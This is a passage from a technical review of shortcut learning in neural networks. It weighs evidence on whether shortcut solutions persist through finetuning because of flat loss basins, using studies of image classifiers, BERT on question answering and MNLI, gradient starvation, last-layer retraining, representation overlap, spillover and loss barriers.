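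Networks trained on images where all four cues agree almost never learn to classify by orientation. To get one that does, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNet20 on images with every combination of features, labelled by orientation alone. They did the same for the other cues. They then moved each network's weights in two random directions and plotted the loss on the images where all four cues agree. From looking at these plots, they concluded that colour solutions have a flatter, wider surface than orientation solutions.

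They repeated the experiment on photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age. Networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully explained how the networks classified the training faces, so there was probably another cue that nobody had labelled. The loss surface looked slightly flatter around the ethnicity solution than around the age solution.

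To quantify the plots, an appendix gives the average rise in loss over 100 random directions, which at small distances is proportional to the Hessian trace. For the drawn shapes, the loss rose fastest around the orientation solution and more smoothly around the other three. For faces, it rose fastest around the gender solution, although networks preferred gender to age. Flatness therefore matches preference at the extremes of the ranking for the drawn shapes, but not throughout the ranking for faces.

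The orientation solution may also look sharper simply because the network fit its training data poorly. Even the largest ResNet20 in their complexity estimates could not get its training error on the orientation labels below 1 percent. If the network in the plots was about that size, it probably fit those labels poorly too. A poorly fit network is less confident, and lower confidence can make a solution look sharper whatever cue it uses.

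### Do perturbed networks return to the same cue?

A second test measures the width of a basin directly. Scimeca and colleagues started from a network that used a known cue, moved its weights a certain distance in a random direction, trained it again for 50 epochs (passes through the data) and checked which cue it used. They defined the width of the original cue's basin as the distance at which the network stopped returning to that cue.

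Networks that started near a colour solution went back to colour even after large perturbations. Around the other solutions, the further away training started, the more the retrained network followed colour. The results for the drawn shapes line up with the complexity estimates fairly well:

| Cue | ResNet20's order of preference | Smallest network that learned the cue | Rank by width of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
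| Colour | 1 | 1,200 weights | 1 |
| Size | 2 | 4,600 weights | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 weights | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 weights | 4 |

The last column reverses the order of size and shape. For faces, the order of the basins matched the order of preference, but the retrained networks did not come to rely clearly on any one cue within the 50 epochs.

This test is more relevant to persistence than the plots are, because it includes further training. But the colour result is hard to interpret, because a large enough perturbation destroys what the network has learned and leaves it close to a random starting point, and networks trained from random weights learn to use colour anyway. So a network could return to colour from far away because the colour basin is wide, or because training leads to colour from nearly any starting point. The test also involves no counterexamples,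 so it doesn't show whether a network in a wide basin would stay there when trained on them.

Scimeca and colleagues also looked for curved paths between solutions along which the loss stays near zero on images where all the cues agree. They found one even between colour and orientation. Networks along that path used colour for most of the way and switched quickly to orientation near the end. This fits their view that colour solutions take up more of the weight space, which they explain with the volume argument. It also means that on these data, a network could in principle move from colour to orientation with its training loss staying near zero, although nothing in the data would push it to do so.

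### Image studies with artificial shortcuts

Two other studies from 2022 compare a network that uses a shortcut with one that has no shortcut available, which is closer to claim 2. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to stop others from training networks on people's images without permission. They changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a different pixel position and colour for each class. ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet20, then scored only 15.56 percent on ordinary test images, against 94.01 percent after training on unmodified images. Its loss surface looked much flatter than after training on unmodified images, and Wu and colleagues inferred that its minimum was harder to escape.

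They did not test that inference, which would have required finetuning the shortcut network on unmodified images. They did the reverse. They finetuned a network trained on unmodified images on the altered ones, and report that it ended up using the shortcut too, even though it classified 99.52 percent of the altered images correctly before finetuning. Finetuning can therefore move a network from a good solution to a shortcut, which counts somewhat against claim 3, that finetuning tends to stay in the region where it starts.

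In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as odd or even after adding a small white patch to every even digit. They plotted the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones and found it "surprisingly flat" around the final weights, whereas the loss for a network trained without the patch formed a valley there. For the case where only some of the even digits had the patch, they speculated that finding the shortcut permanently damages a network's ability to find better solutions. They left the link between curvature and shortcuts to future work.

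In both studies, the two networks learned from different data. A single pixel or a white patch makes the training task very easy, so a network can become extremely confident, and that confidence alone flattens the loss surface. Neither study separates this effect from any effect of the shortcut itself.

### Shortcuts in question answering

The main evidence from language models comes from *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022). Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa finetuned BERT and RoBERTa, which share an architecture but have different pretrained weights, on four datasets. In SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, the model answers a question by selecting part of a passage, while in RACE and ReClor it chooses one of four options.

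For the first kind of task they studied three shortcuts:

- Answer position: take the answer from the first sentence.
- Word matching: take it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question.
- Type matching: if the question asks for a person, say, pick the only person in the passage.

The two shortcuts studied for multiple choice were word-label correlation and lexical overlap. Word-label correlation relies on a single word that appears unusually often in correct options ("and" in RACE, "a" in ReClor). Lexical overlap means choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the passage and question, similar to the overlap rule in MNLI.

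Their first experiment has the same design as the one with drawn shapes. They trained networks on questions that every shortcut answers correctly, then tested them on questions where only one shortcut works. On SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, both networks did best on questions where only the answer-position shortcut worked, and they learned that shortcut within a few hundred steps. The networks also did better on questions where only word matching or only type matching worked than on questions where no shortcut worked, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts.

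On RACE and ReClor, the networks relied more on lexical overlap early in training but ended up preferring word-label correlation. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network can already compare words across a text, but needs hundreds of training steps to learn that "and" is a sign of a correct answer. This complicates claim 1 because the first shortcut a network learns may not be the one it ends up using. The networks shifted towards the second shortcut even though the training data never contradicted the first.

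For the loss plots, a separate network was trained for each shortcut, on questions where only that shortcut works. The plots show each network's loss on questions where all the shortcuts work, again in two random directions. The preferred shortcuts, answer position and word-label correlation, tended to lie in "flatter and deeper" surfaces, and the order of flatness roughly matched the order of preference.

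In the question-answering study, the questions used to plot the loss don't overlap with those used to train each network. The word-matching network, for example, was trained only on questions whose answers are outside the first sentence, but its loss is plotted only on questions whose answers are in the first sentence. Its weights therefore may not be at a minimum of the plotted loss, and a shallower, steeper surface could reflect only the difference between the two sets of questions. Scimeca and colleagues avoided this problem by training the network for each cue on images that included the kind used for the plot.

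### How many bits each shortcut saves

The third experiment replaces visual judgement with a number. Shinoda and colleagues estimated the minimum description length of the answers: roughly, how many bits it takes to communicate the correct answers to someone who already has the questions. They trained a network on the first 0.1 percent of a dataset, used it to predict the answers in the next part, trained a new network on everything so far, and continued until they had covered the whole dataset. The estimate adds up the cost of all the predictions:

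$$\mathrm{MDL} = \sum_{i} \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, and the first part is coded by uniform guessing. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of one half, that answer costs one bit. A network that learns quickly soon predicts well and keeps the total low. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits, for data on which only the named shortcut works:

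| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Answer position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| SQuAD | Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | Answer position | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| NaturalQuestions | Word matching | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| NaturalQuestions | Type matching | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Word-label correlation | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Lexical overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
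| ReClor | Word-label correlation | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| ReClor | Lexical overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The datasets differ in size, so the totals can only be compared within a dataset. The preferred shortcut has the lowest total in every case except RoBERTa on SQuAD. There, word matching has a lower total than answer position, even though RoBERTa preferred answer position in the first experiment.

The ReClor figures come from only 300 questions. Guessing among four options gives a loss of 2 bits per question, or 600 bits in total, so networks with a total loss of 520 to 550 bits had barely begun to learn lexical overlap.

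On the whole, these numbers are better evidence than the plots are that networks prefer shortcuts they can learn from few examples. But they measure how easily a network learns a shortcut, which may or may not correlate with flatness.

### What two random directions can show

A plot along two random directions says very little about a surface with millions of dimensions. If $u$ is a random direction of length 1 and the network has $d$ weights, the average curvature along $u$ is

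$$\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top H u\big] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{d}$$

so a random direction mostly shows the average of all the curvatures. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, which is roughly the size of BERT, and its loss surface is completely flat except in one direction with a curvature of 100. A random direction will have a curvature of about 0.000001, and the plot will look flat. Finetuning could still move the weights along the one steep direction.

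The plots also show the loss only on data where the shortcut works, not the new surface that counterexamples create.

Judging flatness by eye adds further uncertainty, which researchers can avoid by measuring flatness numerically. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses four measures: the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, each estimated at the minimum and from finite perturbations. All four account for the size of each weight, which reduces the effect of rescaling. Researchers could apply the same measures to networks that use different cues but have equal training loss.

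### A numerical test with the overlap rule

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) comes closest to such a test in a language model. It uses networks from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, in which McCoy and colleagues finetuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random seed. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but they followed the overlap rule to very different degrees. On one group of HANS sentences, accuracy ranged from about 5 to 55 percent.

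The 2023 study measured the sharpness of 50 of these networks as the largest rise in loss when each weight can change by a small amount in proportion to its size. The researchers computed this with and without normalizing the network's output scores, a step that should remove much of the effect of confidence. If the overlap rule lay in a flatter region, the networks that relied on it most should have been the flattest. But the correlation between sharpness and error on HANS never exceeded 0.04.

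This is fairly strong evidence against claim 2 for the overlap rule, and it is better than the question-answering plots because it uses numbers, many networks and a control for confidence. It is still limited, because all 50 networks started from the same pretrained weights and even the best of them got 45 percent of that group of HANS sentences wrong. The comparison is therefore between networks that rely more on the shortcut and networks that rely less on it. A network that had fully learned the intended solution might still be sharper than any of them.

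Nobody appears to have published a similar measurement for a larger language model in 2025 or 2026. One reason is the compute required. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most studies of Hessian sharpness use networks of around 10 million weights, and proposes a substitute that takes less compute and works for large language models. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off between flatness and depth in pretraining, in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones. Both papers concern training in general and don't look at shortcuts. If the trade-off also held in finetuning, it would be a little surprising for the preferred shortcuts in question answering to be both flatter and deeper. Their extra depth may simply mean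 that those networks fit the plotted data better.

### Do easier shortcuts need more counterexamples?

In their fourth experiment, Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the training data from 0 to 1 while keeping the number of questions fixed. They used only BERT, with 5,000 questions from SQuAD and 4,000 from RACE. For each shortcut, they looked for the share at which BERT did equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails.

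The network scored equally well on questions where the shortcut works and questions where it fails when the share of counterexamples was 0.7 for answer position, 0.8 for word-label correlation and 0.9 for lexical overlap. For word matching and type matching, it did better at nearly every share on the questions where the shortcut works. The easier shortcuts thus needed fewer counterexamples. They also had flatter loss surfaces, so the result runs against claim 4, that flatter shortcuts are harder to get rid of.

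It also seems to conflict with an earlier study by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. Shinoda and colleagues describe that study as showing that the easier a shortcut's cue is to extract from a network, the more counterexamples the network needs. But the study's finding is about how easy the cue is to extract compared with the feature that the intended solution uses. Lovering and colleagues divided the description length of the cue by that of the intended feature, so a high ratio means that the intended feature is easy to extract relative to the cue.

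Their simplest experiment used sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, and the intended feature varied. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors on counterexamples even though they made up only 0.1 percent of its training data (200 of 200,000 examples). When the intended feature was that the first number equals the last, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

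They then finetuned several language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of a cue and an intended feature. In one pair, the intended feature was the correct use of words such as "ever", and the cue was the presence of a negation. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is a counterexample because it contains a negation but is ungrammatical. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the network became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained language model. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the cue, networks often used the intended feature without any counterexamples.

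This could explain why BERT follows the overlap rule even though it contains the relevant grammatical information, since word overlap is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes the effect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) studies the same question in finetuning by reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labelled answers.

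The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If the intended feature stays the same, an easier cue lowers the ratio and should require more counterexamples. But in question answering, nobody measured how hard the alternatives to answer position were. A network that stops using answer position can use word matching instead, which is also fairly easy, and Shinoda and colleagues did not exclude questions that word matching can answer from their counterexamples. A few counterexamples may therefore be enough to stop the network from using answer position, because it only has to switch to another shortcut.

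The studies also use different standards of success. Lovering and colleagues required near-perfect performance, whereas Shinoda and colleagues required equal scores on two sets of questions. A question that closely matches one sentence of the passage is probably easier even for a careful reader, so the scores can still differ after the network stops using the shortcut.

Shares of 0.7 to 0.9 also don't allow a neutral comparison of shortcuts. A cue that picks out one of four options and carries no information is wrong about 75 percent of the time. At a share of 0.9, the option with the most overlap is correct in only 10 percent of the training questions, so a network can lower its training loss by avoiding that option. The scores may meet there because a bias against overlap offsets the effect of the easier questions. The differences between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 could therefore come partly from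 how often each cue would be right by chance.

An easy cue might also be easier to unlearn. Suppose the cue appears in a network's internal features with strength $c$ and contributes $wc$ to the output score. A gradient step on $w$ changes that contribution by an amount proportional to $c^2$, whether the example supports the cue or contradicts it, so a strongly represented cue would be both learned and unlearned quickly. With the logistic loss, the curvature with respect to $w$ is $c^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. At equal confidence, the loss would therefore be sharper for the easier cue, contrary to claim 2.

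Lovering and colleagues' result is the better supported of the two, since it covers 20 pairs and several networks, but they didn't measure flatness. Shinoda and colleagues studied both flatness and counterexamples, and their results don't support claim 4. Like the experiments that added HANS-style pairs to MNLI, both test whether counterexamples prevent shortcut solutions rather than remove them, because finetuning included the counterexamples from the first step.

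## When finetuning data pull against a shortcut, and when they do not

The main alternative to the geometric account is that shortcuts persist because nothing in the finetuning data pushes the network away from them. This explanation doesn't involve flatness, and a classifier with two weights is enough to show when it applies.

### A classifier with two weights

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1 and the intended feature $z$ always equals the label. The cue $c$ is +1 or −1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The classifier predicts the sign of $w_c c + w_z z$. Earlier training left it with $w_c = 5$ and $w_z = 1$, so its prediction matches the cue whenever the cue and the intended feature have opposite signs.

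With the margin $m = y(w_c c + w_z z)$ and the same logistic loss as before, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_c} = -q\,y\,c, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_z} = -q\,y\,z, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. It works as an error signal: when the classifier is confidently right, $q$ is close to zero and neither weight changes much.

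On cue-free data, $c$ is zero, so the gradient on the cue weight is exactly zero. Suppose finetuning raises the intended weight from 1 to 4. The loss on the cue-free data falls from 0.31 to 0.02, but when the cue and the intended feature conflict, the margin is 4 − 5 = −1, and the classifier still misclassifies the example.

On counterexamples, the initial margin is 1 − 5 = −4. The loss is about 4.02 and the gradient on the cue weight is about 0.98, so gradient descent lowers the cue weight from the first step and raises the intended weight equally fast.

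Neither outcome depends on how flat the old loss surface was. Both explanations predict that a shortcut will survive finetuning on data without the cue, so its survival there is not evidence for the geometric account. Only finetuning with counterexamples can distinguish the two explanations.

Many real datasets contain a few counterexamples among many examples on which the shortcut works. With 1 percent counterexamples, the average gradient on the cue weight is

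$$0.01 \times 0.982 - 0.99 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.007$$

which is about 130 times weaker than with counterexamples alone. If counterexamples made up less than about 0.25 percent of the data, finetuning would at first strengthen the cue.

We can also work out how long the classifier takes to start getting conflicting cases right. Under continuous gradient descent, with time measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the answers are

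$$t_{\text{cue-free}} = w_c + e^{w_c} - 1 - e, \qquad t_{\text{counter}} = \frac{w_c - e^{1 - w_c}}{2s}$$

where $w_c$ is the starting weight on the cue and $s$ is the share of counterexamples. The other examples raise both weights equally, so they don't affect which one wins.

| Finetuning data | Time, cue weight 5 | Time, cue weight 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples only | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 percent counterexamples | 249 | 350 |
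| Cue-free | 150 | 1,100 |

Cue-free data can eventually fix the errors, because the intended weight grows until it outweighs the cue. For the weaker cue, this is faster than training with 1 percent counterexamples. However, the time needed grows exponentially with the cue weight, but only about linearly with counterexamples. Finetuning runs are usually short, which may partly explain why BERT needed such high shares of counterexamples in question answering.

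### Why the intended feature was weak to begin with

The starting weights of 5 and 1 are what we would expect if one feature is easier to learn than another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength. Once the network fits an example using the cue, the error signal for that example shrinks, so the other features receive almost no gradient. In the two-weight classifier, an example on which both features agree has a margin of 6 and an error signal of 0.0025. Without the cue, the margin would be 1 and the error signal 0.27, more than 100 times larger.

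The effect also appears at the end of training. Let $s_j$ be the strength of feature $j$, meaning the size of its input value, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of weight decay. If every example contains both features, each one's contribution to the final margin is

$$z_j = \frac{s_j^2\, q}{\lambda}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_1 + z_2}}$$

Pezeshki and colleagues say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if $z_2$ falls as $s_1^2$ rises. That must happen here because $z_2$ is proportional to $q$, and a stronger first feature lowers $q$ by raising the margin. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, an intended feature of strength 1 would contribute about 4.5 to the margin on its own. Adding a cue with $s_1^2 = 5$ cuts this to about 1, while the cue contributes about 5.

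Their theorem covers the case where the two features occur together in only some examples. It assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights.

They also propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. In one test, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Colour matched the label for 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images, and label noise limited the best possible accuracy to 75 percent. Test accuracy was 23.7 percent with ordinary training and 68.4 percent with spectral decoupling. The network trained with spectral decoupling had also learned the colour cue, since both networks scored 9.4 percent when colour was the only cue. But it was less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could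 override colour in its predictions. The researchers tuned the penalty on the test data, so they present the result only as evidence that the penalty can change which features a network learns.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate gradient starvation with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes little error from which it could learn chess. Finetuning on cue-free data is like giving it the same book without the arrows. The error signal returns and the network can learn chess, but nothing stops it from following an arrow if one reappears.

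Starvation also offers another explanation for any effect of SAM on shortcuts. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024) measured how well a linear classifier could predict an easy and a hard feature from a network's last layer. On photographs of faces, the error for the hard feature was 20.9 percent after SGD and 15.1 percent after SAM. On three other image datasets, SAM lowered this error by one to three percentage points. They analysed a small artificial task and attributed the improvement to two changes in the gradient. SAM gives the training examples more equal weight, and it slows the learning of features that the network already represents well. SAM could therefore make a network less dependent on a shortcut even if flatness played no role.

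### Training on after the loss is small

If a learned cue starves the other features, longer training might make the imbalance worse. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyse this for networks with two layers and very small initial weights. Early in training, each neuron's input weights $v$ move according to a function that depends only on the data:

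$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, \phi(v, x_i)$$

Here $\phi$ is a smoothed version of the ReLU, so $G$ measures how well a neuron's output matches the labels. Neurons pointing in the directions where $|G|$ is largest grow fastest, and the rest stay negligible by comparison. Adding neurons does not add directions, so even a very wide network ends up using only a few features. In the next phase, the neurons that grew fastest keep growing without changing direction much.

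The analysis of the last phase, in which the loss approaches zero, uses data with positive examples clustered around two opposite points on one axis and negative examples around two opposite points on another, so no straight line separates the classes. The network converges to a solution that uses only the four cluster directions, and all other directions become negligible relative to them. This result relies on an assumption about how a network with four neurons behaves, which simulations support.

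From this, Tsoy and Konstantinov conjecture that networks trained to a very small loss are harder to finetune. They tested this with pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph. The digit always matched the photograph's class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. At intervals, they fitted a linear classifier to the last layer's features to recognize the photographs in test pictures. Its accuracy peaked at about 45 percent, compared with around 90 percent for a network trained on the photographs alone. With mild regularization, accuracy then fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256.

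Without regularization, the linear classifier lost no accuracy, but it needed much larger weights, so the information about the photographs was still present at a smaller scale. That smaller scale could matter for finetuning because the effect of a gradient step is proportional to the square of a feature's strength. A feature at a tenth of its former strength therefore changes the output 100 times more slowly. However, the experiment tests the conjecture only indirectly, since it fitted a linear classifier and did not finetune the whole network.

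If the conjecture is right, the extra confidence that flattens the loss surface would come with weaker features for the intended solution. Researchers comparing early and late versions of the same network could then find that flatter shortcuts are harder to remove, even if flatness did not make them harder to remove.

### Retraining only the last layer

How hard a shortcut is to remove should depend on whether the network already has the features for the intended solution. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, treat a classifier as a set of features $\Phi(x)$ followed by a linear layer. They keep the features and fit a new linear layer on a small dataset in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If this restores accuracy, the network already had the features it needed, and changing the last layer is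 enough to remove the shortcut.

Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is the shortcut. When the background matched the bird in every training image, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4 percent. The same network's accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. A network trained on grey backgrounds from the start reached 95.5 percent, so the first network could recognize birds almost as well but relied on the background when the two conflicted. The first network started from weights pretrained on a large image dataset, which probably supplied much of what it needed to recognize birds.

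The next table shows accuracy on the worst group before and after last-layer retraining. The last column is for Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Cue | Before | After | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
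| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

The last two rows are for BERT. On CivilComments, changing only the last layer worked as well as training the whole network with Group DRO. On MultiNLI, it achieved about three quarters of the improvement that Group DRO did. The MultiNLI shortcut is to predict "contradiction" when a sentence contains a word such as "never", so the result doesn't show that changing only the last layer would also work against the overlap rule.

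These results count against the geometric account for the shortcuts in question. With fixed features, the loss of a linear classifier is a convex function of its weights, so it has no separate basins and no loss barriers. Where last-layer retraining works, the network can leave the shortcut without crossing a barrier, however wide the region around it is. The retraining data also contain many counterexamples to the shortcut, because every combination of label and cue appears equally often. The two-weight classifier quickly stops relying on its shortcut under the same condition.

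Last-layer retraining has limits, though. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that combined a simple top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly during training, the networks had 0 percent accuracy on images whose halves indicated different labels. A linear classifier using the networks' features could still identify digits or clothing in the bottom half, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. When the top half indicated the wrong label in 1 percent of the training images, the classifier could identify cars and trucks too. A small share of counterexamples in the initial training data can therefore greatly affect how well retraining the last layer works later.

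Reliance on texture was also hard to remove. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard image classifier classifies it by shape only 21.4 percent of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34 percent, while a whole network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4 percent. Du (2023) likewise found in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* that last-layer retraining recovered only part of the lost accuracy on artificial images with a very strong cue.

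A network that fails in this way may still have the intended features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard useful information before it reaches the last layer. They fitted a new classifier to features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

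### When the cue and the task share a direction

The cue and the intended feature are separate in the two-weight classifier, but in a language model both are patterns of activity across many shared units, and these patterns may overlap.

A positive overlap between the representations of the cue and the intended feature makes the shortcut harder to remove with either cue-free data or counterexamples. Let the unit vectors $a$ and $b$ represent the cue and the intended feature, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. A classifier with weight vector $v$ has a response of $v \cdot a$ to the cue and $v \cdot b$ to the intended feature. Training on cue-free data moves $v$ along $b$, which changes the cue response by $\rho$ for every unit it adds to the intended response. If $\rho$ is 0.3, raising the intended response from 1 to 4 also raises the cue response from 5 to 5.9. Training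 on counterexamples moves $v$ along $b - a$, so the margin $v \cdot b - v \cdot a$ improves at a rate proportional to $1 - \rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.3, this is 30 percent slower than with no overlap.

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to measure such overlap in two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Singh finetuned them on data with a known cue. At each layer, Singh then fitted one linear classifier to predict the task label and another to predict the cue, and took the absolute cosine between the two classifiers' weights. Two of the cues were artificial and were added to film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. In one version, the negative reviews were in capitals, and in the other, the two classes began with different speaker labels. The third cue was word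 overlap in MNLI, with the labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment.

When capitals were the cue in 99 percent of the training reviews, Llama classified 49.0 percent of unaltered reviews correctly, down from 93.2 percent without the cue. The measured overlap was around 0.3 for both models. The models could also read the speaker labels almost perfectly, but Gemma still classified 84.2 percent of unaltered reviews correctly. Singh concludes that a readable cue does little harm unless its direction aligns with the task's direction.

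The MNLI experiment resembles the two-weight classifier with 1 percent counterexamples. When word overlap agreed with the label in 99 percent of the training pairs, Llama scored 95.8 percent on pairs where the cue worked and 81.1 percent on a balanced set. Singh also tried training a model, finding the training examples it got wrong, and giving them more weight in a second run. This helped little because the first model got few examples wrong, only 92 of 10,000 MNLI pairs and 7 of 10,000 reviews in the experiment with capitals.

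The evidence that overlap causes the failures is weak. Singh added a penalty that pushes the two directions apart and reports that, for both capitals and word overlap, it raised accuracy on the tests where the cue doesn't help. But all four reported gains are exactly 10.0 percentage points, which would be a remarkable coincidence across two models and two tasks. In the plots of overlap during training, the values for MNLI are also no higher than those for the speaker labels, which were meant to be the harmless comparison. Because the overlap measure ignores the sign of the cosine, it can't show whether cue-free finetuning would strengthen or weaken the cue.

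### Small weight changes with wide effects

Because a network uses the same weights for all inputs, finetuning on one kind of input can also change its behaviour on others. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this spillover in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. One of their motivating cases is a language model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century.

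It is natural to think that spillover happens because finetuning moves the weights too far. A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows why that is wrong. To change its output on an input $x_1$ by an amount $r$, gradient descent moves the weights by $r x_1 / \lVert x_1 \rVert^2$. The output on another input $x_2$ then changes by

$$r\, \frac{x_1 \cdot x_2}{\lVert x_1 \rVert^2}$$

If we make all the inputs 10 times larger, the weights need to move only a tenth as far, but the output on $x_2$ changes by exactly the same amount. The effect on other inputs depends on the direction in which the weights move and on how sensitive the outputs are to movement in that direction.

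Awasthi and colleagues prove a version of this for non-linear models. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output over some set of other inputs, and show that

$$\text{spillover} \ge C \left( \frac{\gamma\, \lVert r_0 \rVert}{\sigma_{\max}} \right)^2$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $r_0$ lists the model's initial errors on the finetuning examples, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest sensitivity of its outputs on those examples to a unit change in the weights. The overlap $\gamma$, which appears in the numerator, is the smallest root-mean-square change on the other inputs that a unit step causes in any direction the finetuning examples can push the weights. If $\gamma$ is well above zero, fitting the finetuning examples must change the model's behaviour on the other inputs.

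The theorem assumes squared loss and weight changes small enough that the model behaves almost linearly. The bound also gets weaker as the number of finetuning examples grows, because with more directions, one is more likely to have little effect elsewhere. The experiments cover only linear and simple non-linear models. In these models, spillover followed the overlap closely, but the distance between inputs did not predict it.

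Cue-free finetuning will therefore rarely leave a shortcut completely unchanged in a real network. Training on pairs without word overlap could still change how a language model treats pairs with it. The bound gives only the minimum size of the change, not its direction, so the shortcut could become stronger or weaker. Spillover can also be useful, because it allows a limited number of counterexamples to change a model's behaviour on similar sentences it has never seen.

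Spillover also weakens the step from claim 3 to claim 4 in the geometric account. Finetuning may well leave the weights close to where they started, but a small move in a direction the cue depends on can remove the shortcut.

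## Loss barriers between shortcut and intended solutions

According to claim 3 of the geometric account, finetuning tends to stay in the region of the loss surface where it starts. The distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to whether they are in the same region, since a small change to the weights can remove a shortcut and a large one can leave it in place. Researchers therefore usually look for a loss barrier, a rise in loss along a path between the two networks' weights.

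### How to measure a barrier

Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be two sets of weights with low loss on the same dataset $D$. The points on the straight line between them are

$$w(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,w_A + \alpha\,w_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The barrier height is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

$$B(w_A, w_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(w(\alpha); D) - (1-\alpha)\,L(w_A; D) - \alpha\,L(w_B; D)\Big]$$

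Two networks are linearly connected if this height is zero or, in practice, close to zero.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. One example is the two-weight network that predicts $abx$ and has to output 1 when $x$ is 1. The weights $a = b = 1$ and $a = b = -1$ compute the same function, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is 0 and the loss is ½. To reduce this problem, researchers often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the barrier, since reordering doesn't change the function.

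A barrier on the straight line also doesn't rule out a way around it. Give the network a second hidden neuron, so that it predicts $(a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2)x$, and move the weights along the path

$$a_1 = b_1 = \cos\theta, \qquad a_2 = b_2 = \sin\theta, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le \pi$$

The output is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ everywhere on this half-circle, so the loss stays at zero. The loss still reaches ½ on the straight line between the half-circle's ends.

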